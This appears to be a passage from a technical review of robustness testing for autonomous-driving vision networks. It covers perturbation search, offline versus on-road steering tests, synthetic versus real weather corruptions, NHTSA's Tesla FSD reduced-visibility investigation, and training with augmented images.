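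1. Generate 75 tests and simulate each for 30 seconds.
2. Score each test by the car's average and maximum cross-track error, the time until it failed, and an indicator of how critical the outcome was.
3. Keep the best tests, combine their numbers and change some of them slightly to create new tests.
4. Repeat for 50 generations.

Tests are compared on four scores, so one counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The search favours large cross-track errors but also, strangely, a long time before failure. A perturbation that sends the car off the road at once is usually more dangerous than one that takes 20 seconds, although favouring late failures might help to find errors that build up slowly. The stated maximum of 7,500 simulations also seems wrong, since 75 tests over 50 generations make 3,750, or about 31 hours of driving.

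The perturbation types need a ranking because of step 3. The algorithm relies on small changes to a number having small effects, which is reasonable for severity or curvature. For perturbation types, it depends on how the tester numbers them. In an alphabetical list, elastic distortion, with a success rate of 98% in Udacity, would come just before false colour, with 24%, so success with one number would be almost no guide to success with the next. If the list runs from the most to the least harmful type, translation (20%), false colour (24%) and snow (30%) are neighbours, and the algorithm can move gradually towards more harmful types. With the default setting, a standard mutation shifts a number by about 1/22 of its range on average, or roughly two places in a list of 49 types.

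Leonhard and colleagues based their ranking on DAVE-2's drives in both Udacity and Donkey Car. The results from the two simulators correlate weakly, so a single ranking cannot suit both. Contrast, for example, is among the least harmful types in Udacity but among the four most harmful in Donkey Car. Perturbations close together in the ranking can also cause different kinds of failure. Histogram equalisation and reduced saturation each led to 24 failures in Udacity, but 18 were timeouts with histogram equalisation and 9 with reduced saturation.

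A different driving network may need yet another ranking. Reusing the DAVE-2 ranking could mislead the search, but measuring a new one with 2,450 drives, as many as the first used, would take about two thirds as many simulations as the search itself.

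## Why component scores predict driving failures poorly

When a network steers from recorded images, an error on one frame does not change the next frame. In a moving car, the same error turns the car slightly, so the next image shows the road from a slightly different position. If the training images contain few such views, the network's next error is likely to be larger.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can become for a program that learns by imitating an expert. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step, measured in situations from the expert's own drives, and a bad step costs at most 1. Over T steps,

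expected cost of the program ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT².

The bound grows with the square of T, the number of frames, because one mistake may spoil every frame after it. At an error rate of ε = 0.0001 per frame, a test on ten seconds of recorded images at 30 frames per second (T = 300) would find 0.03 mistakes on average, but the bound allows the equivalent of 9 bad frames when the network drives. Over twenty seconds, the average on the recording doubles to 0.06, while the bound quadruples to 36. This is the worst case. If the network steers the car back to its path within a few frames, the number of bad frames grows roughly in proportion to driving time. NVIDIA's team added shifted views to DAVE-2's training images to teach it to make these corrections.

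### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

The usual score for a steering network, the mean squared error (MSE), ignores the direction and order of the errors. Take a car with a wheelbase L of 2.8 metres whose front wheels point 1 degree too far left on a straight road. It follows a circle of radius

R = L / tan 1° ≈ 160 m,

and after a distance s it has moved sideways by about s²/(2R). That is 1.25 metres after 20 metres of driving, and 5 metres after 40.

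The error could instead alternate between +1 and −1 degree from frame to frame. At 20 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car travels about 19 centimetres before the next error reverses the previous one, so after 20 metres it is only about 1 centimetre off its line. Both drives have an MSE of exactly 1 square degree.

A working network would steer back against the drift. If it adds k degrees of correction for every metre of offset, a constant error of b degrees leaves the car b/k metres off centre once it has settled. With b = 1 and k = 2, that is half a metre. A perturbation that hides the road edges may weaken this correction while adding little error on images from the middle of the lane, where no correction is needed. Recordings of good driving contain few large offsets, so they reveal little about k. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a comparison of virtual and physical tests, similarly argues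 for testing the whole system because testers cannot anticipate how small individual errors will lead to a failure.

### Earlier comparisons

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks from the Udacity contest, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. In the offline test, the simulator supplied images and correct steering angles, and a network passed if its average error stayed below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network drove and passed if it stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

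The offline and online tests disagreed in 22 scenarios for Autumn and 17 for Chauffeur, and each time the network passed offline and failed online. In one example, its error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

Each network also failed the offline test in 24 scenarios, and all of those drives failed too. For Autumn, this is weak evidence that a large offline error leads to a driving failure, because Autumn failed 46 of its 50 drives, and 24 drives picked at random would all be failures about 6% of the time. Chauffeur failed 41 drives, so the same result would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time, and its offline test clearly did carry information about driving failures.

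Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, added a third network and extended the work to more than 700 scenarios, which took around 350 hours to simulate. They looked for conditions in which offline and online tests nearly always agree, so that testers could skip the slower online tests. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

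Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) present the main dissent in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. They repeated the 2019 experiment and objected to how it measured offline error. They argued that averaging over a whole drive hides a short burst of bad steering. A network that is wrong by 5 degrees for three seconds and by half a degree for the other 27 has an average error of 0.95 degrees, and it passes. They also pointed out that the simulator's autopilot, which supplied the reference angles, follows a different path from the network. Its angles are therefore not correct for the images the network acted on.

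Stocco and colleagues instead measured the steering error over the last three seconds before the car left the road, using the images from that drive. They took the correct angle from the most similar image in the training data. They tested both network designs, Autumn and Chauffeur, with 18 image corruptions, in the Donkey Car simulator and on the small radio-controlled car it models. In the simulator, averaging the error over the whole drive missed 11 of 18 failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur, while the three-second measure missed 2 for Autumn and none for Chauffeur. With clean drives included, the three-second measure agreed with the driving outcome in 94% of simulator cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, it agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn and 81% for Chauffeur (81% in the paper's results table, but 86% in its text).

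This high agreement doesn't make offline error a good predictor. A tester can find the three seconds before a failure only after the car has failed. Also, every failing drive used corrupted images and every successful one used clean images, so a program that only distinguished corrupted from clean images would have scored 100%. The experiment included no corruption that the car could handle, so it cannot show whether offline error separates harmful corruptions from harmless ones.

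The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because a network can make small errors on images from the centre of the lane, drift because of them, and then make large errors on the unfamiliar views from the edge. Ul Haq and colleagues measured the first stage, and Stocco and colleagues measured the last. Stocco and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues in the CARLA simulator, in which two networks with similar offline errors could differ substantially in how well they drove.

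The apparently starker contrast in the 2025 benchmark is weak evidence, because it comes from two different networks doing different tasks on different images. Artificial snow barely lowered SegFormer's IoU, from 0.66 to 0.64, while DAVE-2 completed only 30% of its snowy drives in Udacity but 96% in Donkey Car. A proper comparison needs the same network, on the same road, in both a component test and a driving test.

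### Three tests on a Volkswagen Passat

In their 2026 vehicle study, Lambertenghi and colleagues made that comparison by driving a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand lane. They tested 41 camera perturbations at five levels and 31 laser-scanner (LiDAR) perturbations at three.

For the camera tests, a DAVE-2-style network steered while the car kept a constant 20 km/h. The team had trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The tests had three stages:

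1. Offline, the team perturbed a recording of 128 seconds, or 3,840 images, and compared the network's steering with its own output on the clean images. The main score was the MSE.
2. On the car's computers, they replayed recorded data for ten seconds per perturbation to measure the delay. They excluded 5 camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations that were too slow. The car's messaging software added less than a millisecond per camera image, so the perturbations themselves caused the delays.
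3. On the street, they perturbed the live images while the car drove. They began each perturbation at level 5 and, if the car failed, lowered the level until it succeeded.

They sorted live failures into five types:

- Erratic start: the steering command swings so violently right after activation that the drive cannot begin.
- Understeer: the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outward.
- Oversteer: the car turns too much and sharply leaves its path.
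- Out of road: the car leaves its lane on a straight because sideways error has built up.
- Collision: the car touches a stationary obstacle, such as a parked car.

They also measured cross-track error and steering jitter. They defined jitter as the average change between consecutive steering commands, so the values are not comparable with those in the 2025 benchmark, which derived jitter from the car's sideways movement.

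### What happened on the street

Of the 36 camera perturbations that were fast enough for live driving, 21 let the car finish at the highest level and 15 caused a failure. The outcomes include mismatches in both directions:

| Perturbation | Average offline MSE | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Animated snowflakes | 2.66 | erratic start at levels 2–5 |
| False colour | 1.76 | collision at levels 3–5 |
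| Sun glare | 1.27 | understeer at levels 3–5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | finished at level 5 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | finished at level 5 |
| JPEG artifacts | 0.35 | oversteer at levels 3–5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | oversteer at levels 3–5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | collision at level 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | finished at level 5 |

A steering error with an MSE of 0.10 can be more harmful than it looks. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a deviation of 1.046 as a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel, so deviations must be in radians. The square root of 0.10 is 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees at the steering wheel. If the road wheels turn about one fifteenth as far, a typical ratio, they are off by 1.2 degrees. Errors of this size in random directions would hardly move the car, but a constant error would carry it 1.5 metres sideways in 20 metres. The high-pass filter and Gaussian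 noise have the same MSE, but only one of them led to a collision.

Even so, the high-pass result is weak evidence. The car had covered 96% of the route when it collided, and it completed the same route at level 4, although the offline error hardly changes from one level to the next. One more run at each level might have reversed the outcomes. The raindrops result is puzzling because the offline MSE at the worst level was 1.88, equivalent to about 79 degrees at the steering wheel, yet the live drive was smooth, with a jitter of only 3.3. Rapidly alternating errors would have produced more jitter, so they probably don't explain the success. Perhaps the drops, whose positions are partly random, happened to cover less important parts of the image during that run.

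A car can also finish the route while driving poorly. Under histogram equalisation, jitter rose to 13.1, the highest for any camera perturbation under which the car finished, so the steering was very unsteady. Glass blur had a similar cross-track error on its successful run but about half the jitter, which suggests that the car drove smoothly but off the intended line, as it would if it only partly corrected a constant error.

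Accumulating error is only part of the explanation. Going by the outcomes listed for each level, the camera failures were 12 erratic starts, 12 cases of oversteer, 7 collisions and 5 cases of understeer. None was an "out of road" failure, the only type the team defines by accumulated sideways error. Erratic starts happen before the car has gone anywhere, so drift cannot have caused them. Some later failures do seem to have built up gradually. With cutout, the cross-track error averaged 0.91 before failure, compared with 0.75 on the successful run. With the high-pass filter, it was no higher than on the successful run, so that failure was more abrupt.

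Camera failures clustered in five places, three of them in the middle of the route, where the car tended to turn too much or too little, or drift into parked cars after a bend. An offline average gives every frame equal weight, whether it shows an empty straight road or the entry to a bend beside a parked car.

### How well offline error ranked the failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are in the same order. Offline MSE had a correlation of 0.56 with live failure rate and 0.50 with jitter. Replacing MSE with the largest steering deviation gave almost the same correlations. The five combinations of perturbation and level with the worst offline MSE included none of the five with the highest failure rates. The researchers conclude that offline scores do not reliably identify the most harmful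 perturbations.

Both results make the offline test look worse than it was. The team reports 119 live runs in total, which works out at roughly one per condition, so most failure rates can only be 0% or 100%. Spearman's correlation then cannot reach 1. If a share p of the conditions fail, a perfect offline ranking, with every failing condition above every successful one, would reach only

√(3p(1 − p)).

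Half of the listed camera runs failed, which gives a ceiling of 0.87, but the ceiling may be lower. The reported confidence interval, 0.46 to 0.64, is narrow for about 72 runs and would fit 180 conditions better. There would be 180 conditions if the team counted the untested lower levels as successes, though this isn't stated in the paper. In that case, only a fifth of the conditions would have failed, and the ceiling would be 0.69.

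The lack of overlap between the five worst conditions offline and the five worst on the street is even less informative. About 36 camera conditions tie for the highest failure rate on the street, so any "worst five" among them is arbitrary. Even if the five conditions with the largest offline errors were all among those 36, a random choice of five from the 36 would include none of them 45% of the time.

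Grouping the perturbations by offline error gives a clearer picture:

| Average offline MSE | Perturbations driven live | Failed at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Below 0.2 | 18 | 2 |

Nine perturbations caused failures at three or more levels, including the six with the highest average offline error, so the offline test found most of the worst cases. It missed JPEG artifacts, glass blur and pasted-in objects, which all caused oversteer at three levels despite an average MSE of 0.35 or less. In the middle group, offline error predicted failures little better than chance. Different cut-offs would change these counts somewhat, but not the overall pattern.

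The LiDAR tests used a modular system, which groups laser points into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it. Of the 20 perturbations the team could test live, 16 caused a failure, usually a collision. The offline score was the share of obstacles the system still detected after the perturbation. The drop in this score had a correlation of only 0.40 with the failure rate. One way of thinning out the laser points left 74% of detections on average, but the car still finished at the strongest level. Impulse noise left 96%, but the car failed at all three levels. During live runs, parked cars briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. An average detection rate doesn't show whether the missed detections are spread out or occur in consecutive scans beside a parked car.

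### One street and few runs

The study made about one run per condition, so it can't separate the effect of a perturbation from ordinary variation between drives. Two failures among the 18 perturbations with the smallest offline errors would be unsurprising if the car failed one drive in ten even with clean images. The same network succeeded in all three clean drives in the fine-tuning experiment, but three successes can't rule out such a failure rate. Repeating only the disputed cases, such as high-pass filtering, pixelation and raindrops, for three runs each would have added modestly to the total of 119 runs.

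The results also come from one car, one street and one speed. The network learned to drive on this street, so it may depend on particular features there, such as a kerb or a wall. A perturbation that hides such a feature could be harmful on this street but not on others. The team trained the network in autumn and tested it in winter, with different parked cars, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At 20 km/h, the network also has more time to correct an error than it would at higher speeds. The car takes 3.6 seconds to travel 20 metres, compared with 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h.

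### Uses for recorded images

A high offline error is a good reason not to go on to a driving test. All six of the worst-scoring perturbations that the team tried on the Passat caused failures, as did all the scenarios with large errors in the 2019 study. But a high error can also be a false alarm. On the small physical car, Stocco and colleagues found large offline errors in 4 of 18 clean cases for Autumn and 5 for Chauffeur, although the car drove safely. In some of these cases, the error arose because the network took a bend in a different style from the human driver.

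A low error deserves much less trust, so testers shouldn't use it to decide which perturbations to skip on the road. They could improve the offline score with almost no extra work by keeping the information that MSE discards. The average signed error would distinguish a constant pull to one side from errors that cancel out, and the change between consecutive commands would show the swings that cause erratic starts. Scoring bends separately would prevent low errors on long straights from masking errors on the bends, where the Passat failed. Testers could also add recordings from a car deliberately placed off centre, to measure whether the network still steers back when the image is perturbed.

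Recorded images are also the only way to test perturbations that run too slowly for live driving. They let engineers examine a failed drive frame by frame, as Stocco and colleagues did.

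## Whether synthetic perturbations stand in for real weather and light

The snowflakes and sun glare that made the Passat fail existed only in its camera images. An engineer can apply such a test to real winter driving only by assuming some link between synthetic and real conditions. The weaker assumption is that networks that do well on perturbed images also do well in real bad weather. The stronger one is that a synthetic effect, such as a fog filter, causes the same errors as real fog. The weaker assumption can hold without the stronger one, because tests with a fog filter might rank ten networks correctly even if the filter causes errors that real fog never would. Whether training on synthetic effects helps in real weather is a separate question that only experiments with retrained networks can settle.

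### Real and synthetic scores for the same networks

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues at the University of Mannheim scored segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, each on both synthetic and real conditions. They list 26 combinations of architecture and feature extractor for Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), including six sizes of SegFormer, and they tested some combinations at two image crop sizes.

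For the synthetic test, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C perturbations to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3. They chose that level because level 1 had proved too weak and level 5 too strong in earlier work. The real images came from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2021. ACDC has about 4,000 labelled street images, split about equally among fog, rain, snow and night. The "correspondences" are photographs of the same places in normal conditions.

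The team then computed Pearson correlations between the networks' synthetic and real scores. This measure is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The last two columns below are calculated from the published correlations:

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval | Chance of ranking two networks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
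| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The intervals assume 26 independent networks, which is generous, since 11 of them are different sizes of SegFormer or InternImage. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, in which case the chance that the better network on the synthetic test is also better on the real one is

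1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A coin toss would get 50%, so the fog filter is a poor guide to which of two networks copes better with fog.

Each network's score under its worst perturbation correlated slightly better with its ACDC score than its average score did. Replacing IoU with other accuracy measures gave correlations between 0.688 and 0.858. The 15 perturbations don't include rain, so there is no result for it.

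Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic perturbations are a reliable proxy, and even that researchers need not collect images in real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* repeats the claim that they can serve as a proxy, but it adds little independent support because it comes from the same group. The overall correlation justifies using synthetic tests to narrow a long list of networks, but the figures for fog and night are too low to justify skipping real images of those conditions.

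The night result may underrate synthetic tests, though. The brightness perturbation in ImageNet-C's published code makes images lighter, by 30% of the full range at severity 3. The Mannheim team therefore compared performance on overly bright images with performance in the dark, which is little evidence of how well a darkening filter would have done.

Oddly, the frost perturbation predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. The team points out that the frost perturbation lays a semi-transparent picture over the scene, so its effect on the network may resemble that of fog. But frost may simply separate robust networks from fragile ones, as many other perturbations might. The intervals for frost and fog also overlap, so part of the difference could be chance. A table of all 15 perturbations against all four real conditions would help test whether the match between filter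 and condition matters. If Gaussian noise predicted performance in snow as well as the snow filter did, the 0.867 would not be evidence that the filter captures anything particular to snow.

### What the correlation leaves open about one network

A strong correlation across models shows that two tests place the models in similar relative positions, even if scores on one test are much lower. Suppose three networks have IoU scores of 70%, 65% and 60% under a fog filter, and 40%, 35% and 30% in real fog. The correlation is 1, but an engineer who requires 50% would approve all three on the synthetic test, and all three would miss that threshold in real fog. A similar gap appeared in the larger Mannheim benchmark, where the 61 object detectors failed almost completely under depth-based fog even though their flat and depth-based scores correlated strongly.

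Even the prediction of relative position is loose. If the networks' ACDC scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting a network's ACDC score from its synthetic average would leave a typical error of

10 × √(1 − 0.759²) ≈ 6.5 points.

An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two good candidates. The correlation also comes from networks trained on Cityscapes in the usual way. If a developer trains a network on the test perturbations, its synthetic score may rise without any gain in its real one, and predictions based on the correlation would then overestimate its performance in bad weather.

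A more basic problem is that good networks tend to do well on everything. Taori and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which covered 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They compared each model with what its accuracy on ordinary images would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy expected from the clean score.

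By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception.

Agnihotri and colleagues do not cite this work or adjust for clean scores. Let a be the correlation of clean scores with synthetic scores, and b the correlation of clean scores with ACDC scores. The correlation that remains after removing the influence of clean accuracy is

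(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With r = 0.759 between perturbed and bad-weather scores, the partial correlation controlling for the clean score would be 0.33 if the clean score correlated at 0.8 with each of them, and about zero if it correlated at 0.87 with each. In the second case, an engineer could learn just as much about performance in bad weather from the clean score alone. The paper doesn't report either of the clean score's correlations, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Taori and colleagues studied photographs of objects, and most of their natural shifts had nothing to do with weather, so their result doesn't settle the question for driving either.

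### Whether a filter causes the same errors

To test the stronger assumption, a researcher would have to keep the scene the same, which ACDC's paired photographs do approximately. They could add synthetic fog to the clear photograph of a street, run the network on both the result and the photograph taken in real fog, and check whether it mislabels the same cars and stretches of road. The Mannheim study instead applied its filters to Cityscapes and took its real weather from ACDC, so the streets and the camera changed along with the weather. The paper shows example images on which one network fails in apparently similar ways, but it doesn't measure how much the errors overlap.

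The snow result itself gives reason to doubt that synthetic perturbations stand in for real weather. Agnihotri and colleagues note that the synthetic snow images look different from real ones to a human observer. Real snow can cover lane markings and kerbs, while a filter that draws falling flakes adds no snow to the road. Networks may therefore rank the same on synthetic and real snow but make different mistakes on each.

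The other conditions have the same problem. ImageNet-C simulates fog by adding a random cloudy pattern regardless of distance, so it doesn't hide the far end of a road first, the way real fog does.

Drawing rain streaks over an image of a dry street does not reproduce how rain changes the road surface. Wet asphalt is darker and reflects brake lights, street lamps and the sky. A lane marking can disappear into a bright reflection, or a network can detect the reflection as an object.

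Darkness also makes camera images noisier relative to the signal, because the noise from the random arrival of light shrinks more slowly than the light itself. In daylight, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has noise of 100, or 1% of the signal. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 electrons with noise of 10, or 10%. Dividing the brightness of a finished daylight image by 100 shrinks both the signal and the noise, so the noise stays at 1%. Real night scenes also contain headlights and deep shadows, which uniform darkening cannot create. Adding noise after darkening, as Cheng and Li did, imitates the sensor more closely but does not reproduce the lighting.

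Even filters with the same name may not be equivalent. Becker and colleagues compared ImageNet-C's "Gaussian blur" with the one in a library for studying perceived image quality, and found that their five levels did not match in appearance or measured distortion. The correlation of 0.349 therefore applies only to ImageNet-C's fog at severity 3. The fog filter in the 2025 benchmark, which lowers contrast and saturation, might give a higher or lower correlation, but no one has compared it with ACDC.

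### Matching perturbations to operating conditions

An engineer would use these results to set a system's operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, provides a hierarchy for describing it. Scenery covers road type and surface condition. Environmental conditions cover weather, illumination and particulates such as fog, dust and smoke. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the car itself. The developer then sets limits for each attribute. A motorway system might allow up to 5 millimetres of rain per hour and require at least 200 metres of visibility. The standard is meant for automated systems that don't need constant supervision, but its categories also suit driver assistance.

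| Perturbation | ODD attribute | Possible unit | What the image change omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | particulates | visibility in metres | thickening with distance |
| Smoke overlay | particulates | visibility in metres | movement around the car |
| Snow | snowfall | visibility, or depth per hour | snow lying on the road |
| Rain overlay | rainfall | millimetres per hour | wet, reflective asphalt |
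| Lower brightness | illumination | lux | sensor noise, headlights |
| Sun glare | illumination | height and direction of the sun | changes as the car turns |

The standard's hierarchy lists rain twice, as rainfall under environmental conditions and as a wet surface under scenery. A rain overlay tests only the rainfall, so passing the test doesn't justify adding wet roads to the ODD.

Defocus, sensor noise, JPEG compression and white balance errors occur in real cars, but they describe the state of the camera, not the surroundings, so they belong in requirements for maintenance and self-diagnosis. Zigzag lines, phase scrambling, sample pairing and edge overlays have no real counterpart, so success under them doesn't widen the conditions in which the car may drive, known as its operational design domain (ODD). Of the 32 perturbations in the 2025 driving tests, only the five in the weather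 family correspond fairly directly to ODD attributes, and frosted glass describes the windscreen as much as the weather.

### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

Fog, dust and glare are also the subject of a US defect investigation. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system despite its name. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area with sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

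On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to NHTSA (2026), the estimated number of vehicles rose to 3,203,754 and the number of crashes to nine. The summary table lists one death and one injury, but also two "injury incidents". Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA is examining whether six more crashes are related.

In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), instead describes a failure to detect that the system's own view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when camera visibility was too poor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this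 software did not recognise the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

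Most perturbation tests would not have checked for this defect, because they measure whether a network's output changes or the car leaves the road, but not whether the system detects its own loss of visibility. The usual test conditions also match the crashes poorly. ACDC has no separate category for glare or dust, and neither was among the 38 perturbations in the 2025 catalogue. PerturbationDrive has since added glare and smoke.

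NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote explains that wipers may deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with light shining into the camera. A raindrop overlay that stays in place for a whole drive could therefore be testing a condition that a working wiper would clear within a second or so.

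In its letter, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with physical parameters such as visibility range. It also asks how long the system takes, once an obscuring condition comes into view, to recognise it and to alert the driver. For the detection software, NHTSA asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, and how often the software raised false alarms or missed a real problem. An alert can fail even when the software works, and NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

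Detection distance is more useful for setting an ODD than a severity level, because it can be converted into a speed. Suppose FSD detects a stationary car in fog at 60 metres and alerts the driver at once. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only if

1.5v + v²/14 ≤ 60,

which gives a top speed of about 20 m/s, or 73 km/h. A later alert would lower that limit.

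Tesla's public statements suggest a much wider range of conditions. The letter quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and another in which the company wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether these statements match what the system does in testing and on the road.

A crash rate for fog or glare cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how far FSD drives in such conditions. Tesla's answer to the letter, due on 12 August 2026, would not fill that gap, because the requested monthly mileage is broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way.

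## Retraining on perturbed images

A perturbation that makes a network fail can also serve as training material. In augmentation, a developer adds altered copies of the training images and keeps the original labels, so that the network learns to give the same answer for both. For a steering network, one step of training works like this:

1. Draw an image x, along with the steering angle y that the human driver chose.
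2. Draw a perturbation k and a severity level s at random, and apply them to make the copy P(x; k, s).
3. Run the network f on both images and compare each output with y.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average of the two errors.

Over N training images, the procedure minimises

J = (1/2N) Σ [ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(P(x; k, s)), y)].

The loss ℓ is the squared steering error here. For segmentation, it would penalize assigning pixels to the wrong class. The sum includes the clean images so that retraining doesn't make the network worse at driving in good conditions.

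### Why it can help and where it can fail

A very small model shows the mechanism. Suppose a program estimates the brightness y of a lane marking as a weighted sum of pixel values, Σwᵢxᵢ. If training adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, the average squared error becomes

(y − Σwᵢxᵢ)² + σ²Σwᵢ².

The second term is the error that the noise adds, and training lowers it by spreading the weight over many pixels. With σ = 30, a program that reads a single pixel is typically off by 30, while one that averages 100 pixels is off by 3. Training on clean images would not favor averaging, because both methods give the right answer on a uniform marking.

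Averaging does not correct for haze, though. If half the light gets through and the fog has a brightness of 220, every pixel of a marking at 200 becomes 210. The average of 100 such pixels is also 210, so the program trained on noise makes the same error as the other one. Real networks are more complicated than this example, but according to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), augmentation rarely improves robustness across all types of corruption.

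Augmentation can also train a model to give wrong outputs. If the perturbation changes the correct answer, as a sideways shift does for steering, the original label is wrong. If the perturbation hides the answer, training with squared error pushes the model toward an average of the plausible answers. Suppose a foggy image is equally likely to show a straight road or a bend that needs 6 degrees of steering. The output with the lowest average squared error is 3 degrees, which is wrong for both roads. Limiting the severity to what people can still read should keep most of these images out of the training set.

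### AugMix and the similarity problem

AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2019 for image classifiers, makes more varied copies than a single filter can. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe its ingredients as nine common transformations, five geometric and four of colour. AugMix applies some of them in sequence and others to separate copies of the image, which it then blends:

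x′ = Σ vⱼTⱼ(x), with weights vⱼ that add up to 1.

It also adds a penalty to the loss when the network's predicted probabilities differ between the original and the altered copies.

Researchers usually remove the test perturbations from the training mix before they measure robustness. Mintun and colleagues doubted that this was enough. They trained each classifier on small photographs altered by one type of transformation, then tested it on motion blur, which was not among the training transformations. Training on geometric transformations helped considerably, but training on colour changes did not help.

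Blending explains this result. For example, a row of pixels across a lane marking might have the values 60, 60, 200, 200, 60, 60. Averaging this row with one copy shifted a pixel to the left and another shifted a pixel to the right gives 60, 107, 153, 153, 107, 60, exactly what a three-pixel mean filter produces. A developer who removes blur from the training mix but keeps blended shifts is therefore still training on blurred images.

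To measure this kind of overlap, the researchers described each transformation by how it moves an image in the feature space of a trained network. They then took the distance from the test corruption c to the nearest training transformation a:

d = min over a of ‖F(a) − average F(c)‖,

where F is the average shift in features. They use the nearest transformation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

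Across 512 combinations of the nine transformations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, and for one published augmentation method the distance did not predict the error in fog either. The measure is therefore weaker for two of the conditions that matter most for driving.

They also built a new set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The last column below is calculated from their error rates:

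| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (transformations found by automatic search) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good. On the dissimilar set, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage and Patch Gaussian almost none. Several robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which suggests that the dissimilar set isn't simply harder. Broad mixtures of augmentations seem to generalise better because they are more likely to contain something close to a new corruption. But even AugMix's benefit varied between corruptions. It cut the error on one new kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2% and left the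 error on a pattern of dark sparkles almost unchanged at about 76%.

### Training steering networks on the worst strengths

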